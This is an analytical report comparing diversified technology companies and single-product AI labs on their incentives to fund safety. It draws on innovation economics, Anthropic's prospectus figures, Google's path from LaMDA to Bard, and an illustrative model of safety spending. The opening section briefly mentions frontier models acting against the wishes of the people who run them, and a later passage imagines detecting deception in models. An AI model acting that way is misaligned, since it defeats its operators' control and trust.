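# Do diversified technology companies or single-product AI labs have stronger incentives to invest in safety?

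## The two kinds of AI company and what counts as investing in safety

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell little else. Most of the others are part of much larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already very large companies before they trained large language models.

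Frontier models can do harm well beyond the companies that sell them, for instance by helping criminals break into computer systems or by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Developers test their models and build in safeguards, but *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats those safeguards as left to each firm's discretion. A firm's incentives to invest in safety therefore matter a good deal, and they may depend on what else the firm owns.

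In this report, a pure-play lab is a company whose revenue and value come almost entirely from its AI models. A diversified company develops frontier AI and also earns large profits from other businesses. Does this difference predict how much a developer spends on safety, or how hard it races its competitors?

Depending on one product could strengthen or weaken a lab's incentive to invest in safety. A serious accident could ruin a single-product lab, which seems like a strong reason for care. But the lab also has a lot to gain from beating its rivals, and no other business to fall back on if it loses. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, described both pressures in its prospectus. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning to investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company also told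 them that its success depends on having the best models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights its admission that, as it pursues those models, capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the core of the business plan is to automate AI research, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

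A diversified company has more to lose in total than a single-product lab, because an AI accident might also damage its other businesses, such as search or cloud computing. But perhaps only a small part of their value is at risk. Such a company can survive coming second in AI, though a rival's AI might also shrink its older businesses.

### Spending on safety and slowing down

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from a model, rather than to make it more capable. The distinction is not always clear, because training a model to follow instructions faithfully prevents some accidents and also improves the product. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is more clearly safety spending, since few customers pay extra for it.

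Racing means giving up testing, safeguards or delay to reach a capability or a market sooner. A company can spend heavily on safety and still race, for example by funding a large safety team and then releasing the model before the team has finished its work.

So "investing in safety" could refer to at least three measures, and they need not rank firms in the same order. Take three imaginary developers:

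| Developer | AI research budget | Safety spending | Safety share | Delay for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $1 billion | 5% | None |
| B | $6 billion | $600 million | 10% | None |
| C | $4 billion | $200 million | 5% | Three months |

A leads on absolute spending, B on the share of research, and C on willingness to delay a release. Absolute spending matters most if the aim is to produce safety techniques, because a good technique costs roughly the same to invent in a large firm as in a small one, and other firms can copy it. The share is a better guide to priorities, but it depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. One percent of that is about $97 million. Alphabet's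 research budget also pays for self-driving cars and much else, so dividing its safety spending by that total would make the company seem to care less about AI safety than it does.

Delaying a release differs from other safety investments because its cost never appears in a safety budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account. If a new model would raise sales by a hypothetical 10%, each month of delay would forgo about $560 million in revenue. At that scale, a lab could find it much cheaper to double its safety team than to hold back a finished model for a few months.

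### Sorting the developers

Anthropic is the best-documented single-product lab because it had to disclose its finances to go public. Its final offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

All of that value depends on one family of models, Claude. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. But the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue between January and September 2026, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's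 massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Revenue was somewhat more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it, according to Reuters, cited by Dina (2026) in *We must pay Google the difference*.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated by product. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note that preceded the public filing, reports that the programming tool Claude Code alone brings in $2.5 billion a year in recurring revenue and holds 54% of the enterprise coding market. PitchBook considers this a risk because, if demand for AI coding levels off, Anthropic's revenue base narrows before it has had time to broaden.

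This dependence matters more because Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its sales. Many customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this whether or not anyone uses Claude. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors. If it lost its five largest customers because of an accident or because it fell behind a competitor, it would lose about a quarter of its revenue and still owe most of its bills.

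OpenAI looks similar, though the evidence is thinner because it has not yet gone public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to do so in 2027. The journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says they showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. OpenAI has no older business to cover such a loss and relies on investors who believe in the models.

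For the diversified companies, the share of revenue that comes from AI depends on what one counts. Some AI revenue is easy to see, such as fees for access to Gemini, Google's family of models. But CNAS lists internal use as a separate market, in which a company earns money from AI indirectly, for example by targeting advertisements better. If a model makes Meta's advertisements more effective, the gain appears as advertising revenue. One could defend a very low figure for Meta or a fairly high one, depending on whether that gain counts as AI revenue. Unlike the pure-play labs, these companies had large profits before the models existed and would probably keep a good part of them if the models vanished.

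xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is the awkward case. It has become hard to tell apart from SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which went public in June 2026. In accounts of Anthropic's computing contracts, Dina names the seller as xAI, Kahn as SpaceXAI and Fried as SpaceX. On that footing xAI belongs with the diversified companies, but with less confidence than the others. A good deal of SpaceX's income may itself come from AI: Anthropic's payments to it could reach $3.1 billion a month, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

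| Developer, December 2026 | Class | Dependence on its own AI models | Other sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pure-play | Nearly all revenue | None of any size |
| Anthropic | Pure-play | Nearly all revenue | None of any size |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Diversified | Partial; models also support search and advertising | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Diversified | Mostly indirect, through advertising | Advertising on social networks |
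| Microsoft | Diversified | Partial; sells its own and other firms' models | Software, cloud computing |
| Amazon | Diversified | Partial; sells its own Nova models and other firms' | Retail, cloud computing |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Diversified, with doubts | Partial | Rockets, satellite internet, computing for rivals |

### Diversified does not mean incumbent

Much writing on AI competition calls the big technology companies "incumbents" and the labs "startups." Corrigan (2025), for example, counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as incumbents in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. These labels are a reasonable shorthand for discussing market power, but in discussions of incentives they conflate two properties when a company can have one without the other.

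In the economics of innovation, an incumbent is a firm that already earns profits in the market an innovation would change, and an entrant is a firm that does not. Either can be a diversified company or a single-product lab. When Google set out to build a chatbot, OpenAI already held that market with ChatGPT, so the single-product lab was the incumbent and the diversified company was the entrant. In web search, Google was the incumbent and OpenAI was the entrant.

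| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure-play lab** | OpenAI in chatbots | OpenAI in web search |
| **Diversified company** | Google in web search | Google in chatbots |

Whether a firm counts as an incumbent therefore depends on the market, and a single product can affect two markets. A better chatbot from Google competes with ChatGPT in a market where Google had little to lose, but it may also draw people away from Google's search page, where Google had a great deal to lose. OpenAI is an incumbent in chatbots, but it made a large loss in 2025, so it had to defend its users and the profits it hoped to earn from them later.

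### Owners with a stake on both sides

The two classes also overlap through ownership. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon also owns notes that could raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but the current terms prevent that. At the offer price, the two companies' stakes were worth about $308 billion together. This is less than 28% of the $1.5 trillion headline valuation, presumably because that valuation counts options and notes that have not yet become shares. Microsoft, a longtime shareholder in OpenAI, also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the flotation.

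These holdings slightly weaken the incentive to compete. Suppose Gemini took business worth $100 billion away from Claude. Alphabet's shareholders would gain $100 billion through Gemini and lose $13.4 billion through Anthropic. Their net gain would still be $86.6 billion, about an eighth less than if Alphabet had no stake in Anthropic.

Amazon and Google have no direct say over safety at Anthropic, because their shares carry no vote. Their leverage comes from their business with the company. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. In 2023 Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but between January and September 2026 that share was about 44%. OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft, which accounted for about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue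 in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Diversified companies also depend on AI labs. Some of Google's and Amazon's revenue from outside their own AI products comes from selling cloud computing to these labs. If an accident at Anthropic halted its growth, both companies would lose expected revenue, even if their own models had caused no harm.

### What the owners would lose, and what everyone else would

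Three quantities make it easier to compare firms. V is the value of a firm's AI business. B is the value of its other businesses. The last, f, is the share of B that an AI accident would destroy, through lost customers, lawsuits, new regulation or anything else. If the accident is bad enough to wipe out the AI business entirely, the owners lose V plus f times B:

value at stake = V + fB

For a pure-play lab, B is close to zero, so the value at stake is about V. For a diversified company, it depends mostly on f, the share of its other businesses that the accident would destroy. In a hypothetical example, a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and a diversified company has an AI business worth $500 billion and other businesses worth $3 trillion. If the accident would destroy a tenth of the other businesses, the diversified company has $800 billion at stake, much less than the lab. If it would destroy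 half, the company has $2 trillion at stake. The two firms have the same amount at stake when f is one third.

Neither figure measures the harm itself. Economists call the difference an externality, a loss that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. A firm acting for its owners spends on safety until the last dollar lowers its own expected loss by a dollar. The public would want it to keep spending until the same is true of everyone's combined expected loss, which can require far more spending when the accident would be catastrophic.

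Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of total harm, and a $5 billion programme would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme would save the world an expected $10 billion, twice its cost. The owners of the $1.5 trillion lab can lose no more than the lab is worth, so the programme would save them only an expected $1.5 billion, and the lab would decline it. The diversified company would decline it too, even if f were one half. Diversification can narrow the gap by putting more of the owners' wealth at risk, but it cannot close the gap when the harm exceeds the value of the whole company. For small, embarrassing incidents the problem may reverse, because the damage to a firm's reputation can exceed the harm to anyone else.

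Insurance may not cover the shortfall. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

How much of the harm a firm bears also depends on its customers. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, and so to demand more safety. Consumers often cannot judge the risks, some of which fall on people who never bought the product. When a company uses a model internally, outsiders may not learn of the danger at all. Customers can differ even between companies of the same kind, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses while another pure-play lab may rely on consumer subscriptions.

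Not every firm has promised to serve its owners alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. In principle, then, Anthropic could fund the $5 billion programme that a company seeking only profit would refuse. In the opinion piece *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, business scholar Chakravorti (2026) is sceptical about how much these commitments affect the company's accounts. He argues that the prospectus considers harms to the public only where they might become costs to Anthropic, and he proposes that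 the company publish a second document on the costs to everyone else.

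## How existing profits change the incentive to innovate first

When a company launches a product that competes with one it already sells, some of the new revenue comes at the expense of the old product. Google had this problem with chatbots, which threatened its search advertising, while OpenAI had no such business to protect. This could make incumbents slower to launch than entrants, but an incumbent also has more to lose if a rival launches first, which is a reason to hurry. Which incentive is stronger depends mostly on how likely the rival is to succeed and how much of the old product's business the new one replaces.

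In a hypothetical market, an incumbent earns $10 billion a year from its current product and an entrant earns nothing. A new product is possible, but only one of the two firms can own it.

| What happens | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 10 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches it | 16 | 0 |
| The entrant launches it | 4 | 7 |

These figures exclude development costs, so they show how much each firm would be willing to pay for the product.

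### The replacement effect

Suppose the incumbent expects no rival. It earns 10 a year without the new product and would earn 16 with it, so the product adds only 6. An outsider with the same idea starts from nothing and would gain 7. If development costs the equivalent of 6.5 a year, the outsider goes ahead and the incumbent doesn't, even though the incumbent would earn more than twice as much with the finished product.

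The replacement effect means that an incumbent gains less from an innovation because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved a version of this for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. He showed that a monopolist always gains less from such an invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. When the saving is small, this is because a monopolist produces less to keep prices up, so it saves money on fewer units. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would, so a tiny saving is worth about half as much to it. The gap between their gains grows with the size of the saving until it equals the monopolist's entire previous profit.

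Arrow's proof explicitly makes the strong assumption that only the monopolist can invent anything. He wrote that a temporary monopoly that cannot keep out new firms with their own innovations should count as closer to competition. By that standard, Google was not a monopolist in 2022, despite its large share of web search, because it could not stop OpenAI from training a model.

The proof is also harder to apply to chatbots, because they are a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, Gilbert (2006) points out that an incumbent can sell the old and new products side by side and charge different customers different prices. If that raised the incumbent's profit after innovating from 16 to 18, its gain over its existing profit would be 8, and it would have more reason to innovate than the outsider, even without a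 rival. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that, in one standard model of differentiated products, a monopolist has the stronger incentive exactly when the new product is higher quality than the old. The replacement effect is more likely to hold when the new product makes the old one obsolete, because the incumbent then has nothing to sell alongside it.

### When a rival might get there first

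Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) adds a rival. In its model, an incumbent monopolist and an entrant compete for a patent, which goes to whichever spends more on research. The incumbent can no longer count on keeping its 10, because one of the two firms will launch the new product. It will earn 16 if it wins the patent and 4 if it loses, so winning is worth 12. Winning is still worth only 7 to the entrant, so the incumbent can profitably outspend it.

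That calculation depends on the difference between the 16 that the incumbent would earn alone and the 11 that the two firms would earn in total if they competed. It does not include the old profit of 10. Competition pushes prices down, so two rivals usually earn less between them than one monopolist would, and the incumbent is the firm that can prevent this loss. Economists call this the pre-emption effect, or the efficiency effect, where "efficiency" refers to collecting profit from customers. An incumbent might also acquire a new product to keep it off the market, which is one worry about takeovers of small drug developers.

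In his survey, Gilbert lists several conditions for this result. The biggest spender must be almost certain to win. The patent must keep everyone else out of the new technology, and there must be no other way into the market. The incumbent must face no competition in its old product. If many similar firms already share the market and the improvement is small, an outsider can have the stronger incentive.

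Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Several companies sell comparable models, and none has a patent that stops the others. A company that spends heavily to be first may get only a few months' lead. That makes pre-emption less valuable than in the example, where the incumbent that wins keeps the whole market.

An incumbent that loses the race for a patent may still be able to buy it from the entrant. In the example, a sale raises their combined profit from 11 to 16, and any price between 7 and 12 a year leaves both better off. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that once such sales are possible, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. The incumbent doesn't need to outspend the entrant because it can buy the patent. Competition law may block a complete sale, but partial sales are common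 in AI. For example, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic gives Google's shareholders some of the profit from a rival's success.

### Uncertain timing and drastic innovations

Most real incumbents lie between having no rival and facing one that is sure to succeed. Let p be the chance that the entrant will launch the new product if the incumbent does not. An incumbent that stands aside then expects 10 with probability 1 − p and 4 with probability p, or 10 − 6p on average. Launching the product itself would bring in 16, so:

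incumbent's stake = 16 − (10 − 6p) = 6 + 6p

The entrant's stake is 7 whatever the value of p. The incumbent therefore has more at stake as soon as p passes one sixth.

A threshold of one sixth is low. An entrant that arrives in ten years does less damage to the incumbent than one that arrives tomorrow, so p should give less weight to later arrivals. If the entrant has a constant yearly success rate h, and the incumbent discounts future profits at a yearly rate r, p should be h/(r + h). With a discount rate of 10%, p reaches one sixth when the entrant's success rate is only 2% a year. On these numbers, the replacement effect would make the incumbent less eager to innovate than the entrant only if the incumbent felt very secure.

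A drastic innovation is so much better than the old product that its owner can ignore competition from the old product. In the example, an entrant with a drastic innovation would earn the full 16 and the incumbent would earn nothing. If the entrant is certain to succeed when the incumbent holds back, each firm has 16 at stake. If the entrant might fail, the incumbent's stake falls to 6 + 10p, where p is the entrant's chance of success, because the incumbent might have kept its old profit by doing nothing.

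| Chance that the entrant launches if the incumbent does not | Incumbent's stake | Entrant's stake | Incumbent's stake, drastic innovation | Entrant's stake, drastic innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| 1/6 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

A product that threatens to wipe out the incumbent's business gives the incumbent more reason to innovate first than a milder threat would, but it raises the entrant's incentive even more.

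*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1982, published 1983) models an incumbent and an entrant that each choose how much to spend on research. Spending more raises a firm's chance of success each year but doesn't guarantee it. When the innovation is drastic, the incumbent spends less than the entrant. Both would win the same prize, but the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of them succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

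The same holds for some, but not all, innovations that fall a little short of drastic. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible cases in which the old product remains a close substitute for the new one and the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant. A chatbot that took a fifth of Google's searches would be such a case, while one that took all of them would be a drastic innovation.

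The models also differ on what happens when there are many challengers. Reinganum, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, considered a series of innovations, each better than the last, and found that a more inventive challenger soon replaces each incumbent. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, found instead that if an incumbent can commit to a research budget in advance and anyone may join the race, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent invests more than any outsider. The intuition is that outsiders keep joining until the race is barely profitable. The old product then becomes obsolete at about the same time whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent can no longer protect it by holding back on research.

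Frontier AI is probably closer to Etro's case, because several well-funded companies are already competing and an incumbent would do little to delay a rival's next model by holding back its own. But entry is hardly free, because a competitor needs billions of dollars of computing power.

### How large the effects were in hard disk drives

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) measured how strong these effects are in the hard disk industry, where a new generation of smaller drives repeatedly displaced the old one. In his data from trade reports, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

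Igami concentrated on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. Slow incumbents might have been protecting their old sales, or they might have been bad at making new products. To separate these explanations, he fitted a model of the industry to historical data. He used prices and quantities to estimate how readily buyers switched between sizes, and therefore how much of an incumbent's old business a new drive would take. From this he estimated what each firm would earn against any number of competitors. He then estimated the one-off cost of innovating that best explained when firms switched, entered or left, given those profits and what they expected their rivals to do.

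The fitted model let him remove one incentive at a time and simulate the industry again. He measured the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference in the share of each that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap in adoption, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The industry as fitted to the data | 10.32 |
| Incumbents ignore the damage to their old sales | 5.27 |
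| Firms ignore their influence on rivals | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and entrants face the same cost of innovating | 51.73 |

Igami removed cannibalisation by splitting every incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to develop new ones. This roughly halved the gap. In the final version of the study, published in 2017, he attributed at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation.

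The pre-emption effect led incumbents to innovate sooner than they otherwise would have, but it wasn't strong enough to close the gap with entrants. Higher innovation costs don't explain the incumbents' delay either. Igami estimated that they paid less than half of what entrants paid, though the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, some of which they could recover by selling it. He suggests that much of what people call inertia in old companies may be the replacement effect.

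The simulated incumbents became more willing to switch as demand for the new drives grew, and in 1988, 37% of those still making only old drives did so. The next year only about 1% of the remaining ones switched, because a dozen firms were already making the new drives and it was no longer worth joining them. An incumbent that delays while it feels safe may hurry when a market takes off, then give up if it is too late.

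This is good evidence that cannibalisation can outweigh pre-emption, but it comes from one industry with unusually predictable technology. Drive makers broadly agreed on what the next generation would look like, and Igami assumes in his model that they foresaw demand correctly. AI developers in 2022 were far less certain about both.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. For the next eighteen months, it gave the public no access to the model beyond a few narrow demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and began admitting users from a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

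A small change to the example brings it closer to Google's position. A conversational answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links and costs more to produce, so launching a chatbot might have lowered Google's annual profit, say from 10 to 9. With no rival in sight, Google would lose 1 a year by launching. But if a rival was sure to launch one otherwise and reduce Google's profit to 4, Google would gain 5 a year by launching, because it would earn 9 instead of 4.

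Reporting from the time supports parts of this account. In *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022), Grant and Metz reported that Google was alarmed by the threat to search. Advertising had supplied more than 80% of its revenue the year before, and Amr Awadallah, a former Google executive, told them that people given a perfect answer would have no reason to click on an advertisement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *Financial Times* in February 2023 that profits from search were incremental for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its own.

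Microsoft is as diversified as Google, but it could risk adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine because it had only a small share of search. Shapiro (2012) notes in *Competition and Innovation* that firms entering from neighbouring markets often act as the disruptive newcomer, as Microsoft did here.

Google's executives gave their staff a different reason for the delay. Elias reported in *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022) that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Executives would be unlikely to tell all their staff that they were holding back a good product to protect advertising, so the fact that they didn't mention this motive is only weak evidence against it. But reputation is also a plausible reason, though not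 the only one.

Concern for reputation explains why Google delayed releasing a chatbot better than it explains why Google then hurried to launch Bard. Google had about as much reputation to lose in February 2023, when it announced Bard, as in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard turned out to contain a factual error. However, the public may well have come to expect mistakes from chatbots after using ChatGPT, which would have made Google's own mistakes less damaging. The timing of Bard's launch can't rule this out.

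Other companies' decisions provide a rough check on the replacement effect. Meta had a reputation to protect but no search revenue, and it released a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, before ChatGPT. That fits the effect. But Meta also withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism that November, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose from systems that make things up. Anthropic fits less well because it had no profits to protect, yet it too had a working chatbot in 2022 that it chose not to release.

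Dutta, Lach and Rustichini show that a firm can earn more by letting a competitor enter early with a low-quality product and launching a superior one later. Google may have waited for this reason, but if so, it released Bard too soon. Shortly after the release, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

Some people at Google did think the technology was unfit for release. Kruppa and Schechner (2023) report in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* that executives turned down researchers who wanted to show an early chatbot to the public, saying it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of those researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google hired them back as part of a licensing deal reportedly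 worth $2.7 billion. This resembles the trade Salant described, in which the incumbent pays for what it did not develop itself.

Several motives probably delayed LaMDA, including protecting search revenue. Nobody has estimated how much each motive mattered, as Igami did for disk drives, so we can only guess how much of the delay was due to search revenue. There is better evidence about why Google then hurried. Its standards, reputation and advertising business were much the same at the end of 2022 as a few months earlier, but it now had a popular rival. Google was too late to pre-empt OpenAI in chatbots, but it could still hope to release the first good AI search engine and to keep its users from leaving in the meantime.

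### Speed is not the same as safety spending

These models all concern how soon a firm innovates and how much it spends to do so. Firms in them do not choose how much to spend on safety, and the new product cannot cause a disaster, whereas in models of AI races it can. Concluding that an incumbent with profits to protect will be the safer developer because it is slower requires assuming that slower development is safer, and that assumption often fails.

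A delay creates time for testing. Google used some of the LaMDA delay this way, and its researchers described in a January 2022 paper how they filtered the model's answers using examples that paid reviewers had labelled as safe or unsafe. But a firm that delays to protect its advertising business has no particular reason to spend the time on safety, and may just assign fewer people to the project.

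This kind of caution also does not last once a rival appears. In *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023), Grant described an internal presentation in which Google planned a fast track for reviewing AI products and proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. In *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Alba and Love reported that members of a review team had judged Bard unready and that the head of the team overruled them. The head of the team replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Even on her account, the company knew of the risks and went ahead quickly. Google's profits had made it slow, but they also gave it a lot to defend, and it raced in the sense used here even though it was very profitable and diversified.

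The replacement effect can weaken an incumbent's incentive to develop a safer product when that product would replace its current one. Suppose someone invents a type of model whose reasoning people can check much more reliably, and customers like it enough to abandon the current type. If the new design would earn its owner 12 a year, an incumbent already earning 10 gains only 2 by developing it, while an outsider gains 12. If development cost 5, the incumbent would not build the safer design unless it feared that someone else would. Shapiro observes that strong incumbents often resist innovations that threaten their position, sometimes by breaking competition law. Telephone companies faced a similar choice between the copper lines they owned and the fibre that would replace them.

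Single-product AI labs are now among the incumbents with the most to lose from a safer model design. If Anthropic had to abandon Claude's current design, it would be replacing the source of nearly all its revenue. A diversified company with few paying users for its own models would have much less to replace, so it would have more reason to back the new design.

Many safety measures are additions to an existing product and leave its profits intact. One example is a better filter for dangerous requests, which is worth more to the developer the more users it covers. If a filter prevents 50 cents of expected losses per user each year, it is worth $400 million a year to a company with 800 million users and $25 million to one with 50 million. Gilbert finds modest evidence that improvements to production processes, which firms tend to use internally, are more profitable for large businesses, and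 a filter is similar enough for the comparison to be useful. But the filter's value depends on how many people use the AI product, and a single-product lab can have more of these users than a diversified company.

Labs also have less incentive to invent safety techniques because competitors can easily copy published ones. Arrow argued that firms underinvest in research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves, and that they underinvest most in basic research. A lab that discovers a general method for detecting deception in models may pay for all the research and receive a small part of the benefit. It could keep the method secret and advertise its models as safer, but then its competitors' models would stay as dangerous as before.

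Diversification itself does have one advantage in this theory, which is that it spreads the risk of research. Insurance against failed research would weaken the incentive to succeed, so Arrow thought the best available solution within private enterprise was a large corporation that in effect insures itself by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. A company like Alphabet can pay for ten risky safety research projects and survive if nine fail. This advantage is smaller than it used to be because, as Shapiro points out, venture capital now finances risky work at small firms too. It also applies equally to risky research on making models more capable, and the results of that research are easier to sell.

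## What an accident would cost the firm: reputation, liability and its own use of the model

A firm acting for its owners keeps spending on safety until another dollar would save them less than a dollar of expected loss. How much it spends depends on what an accident would cost the owners, and owning other businesses can raise or lower that cost.

### How much a firm would spend

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and each billion dollars of safety spending removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. With s as safety spending in billions of dollars:

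probability of an accident = 0.10 × e^(−s)

The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any study. The firm wants to minimise the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss, which is the probability of an accident times the value at stake. With this formula, it should stop spending when the remaining expected loss has fallen to $1 billion, because beyond that point another dollar saves less than a dollar. That gives:

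best s = ln(0.1 × value at stake)

As before, the value at stake is V + fB, where V is the value of the AI business, B is the value of the firm's other businesses, and f is the share of B that an accident would destroy. A single-product lab worth $200 billion has $200 billion at stake and spends $3.0 billion on safety. Suppose a diversified company has an AI business also worth $200 billion, and other businesses worth $2,000 billion. If an accident would destroy a tenth of the value of those other businesses, the company has $400 billion at stake and spends $3.7 billion on safety. This is more than the lab spends in total, but far less as a share of the company's value.

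The comparison changes if the parent company can limit the AI business's own losses. A lab that causes an accident may lose its customers and investors at the same time. A parent with large profits elsewhere can cover the costs, keep the engineers and put a repaired model back into products that people already use. Suppose this support limits the loss on the AI business to $50 billion, and the accident destroys only 1% of the value of the other businesses because advertisers and shoppers barely react. The company then has $70 billion at stake and spends $1.9 billion on safety, about a third less than the lab.

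| Firm | Value at stake, $ billion | Safety spending, $ billion | Spending as a share of firm value | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-play lab | 200 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Diversified company, f = 0.1 | 400 | 3.7 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Diversified company, AI loss limited to 50, f = 0.01 | 70 | 1.9 | 0.09% | 1.4% |

With the parent's backing in place, the diversified company matches the lab's spending only if the accident would destroy 7.5% of its other businesses.

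Doubling the value at stake adds only about $0.7 billion of safety spending because the formula makes the returns to that spending fall quickly. If the probability were 0.10/(1 + s) instead, the three firms would spend $3.5 billion, $5.3 billion and $1.6 billion. The gaps are wider, but the order is the same because it depends only on the value at stake. The order could change if a billion dollars bought more safety at one firm than at another. A company that already employs thousands of security engineers may get more safety from each extra billion, or it may need to spend less extra money.

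The same rule applies to delaying a new model, which could cost Anthropic about $560 million a month in lost sales, as estimated earlier. For a firm with $200 billion at stake, a month's delay is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.28 percentage points. With $400 billion at stake, 0.14 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out what a rival might do in the meantime, which could easily cost the firm more than the lost sales.

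### When one product's failure hurts the others

So a lot depends on f. Some of the damage to a company's other businesses would come from new regulation or lawsuits, but economists have studied reputational damage the most.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that a firm will maintain quality that customers cannot check before they buy only if it earns enough on each sale to have something to lose. Suppose a developer could save $1 billion by skipping its safety tests, but would lose $200 million of profit every year from then on if customers found out. At a discount rate of 10%, that lost profit is worth $2 billion today, so the developer will run the tests only if customers have a better than even chance of finding out. Klein and Leffler saw spending on advertising and logos as a kind of collateral, because a firm cannot recover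 it once its customers have left.

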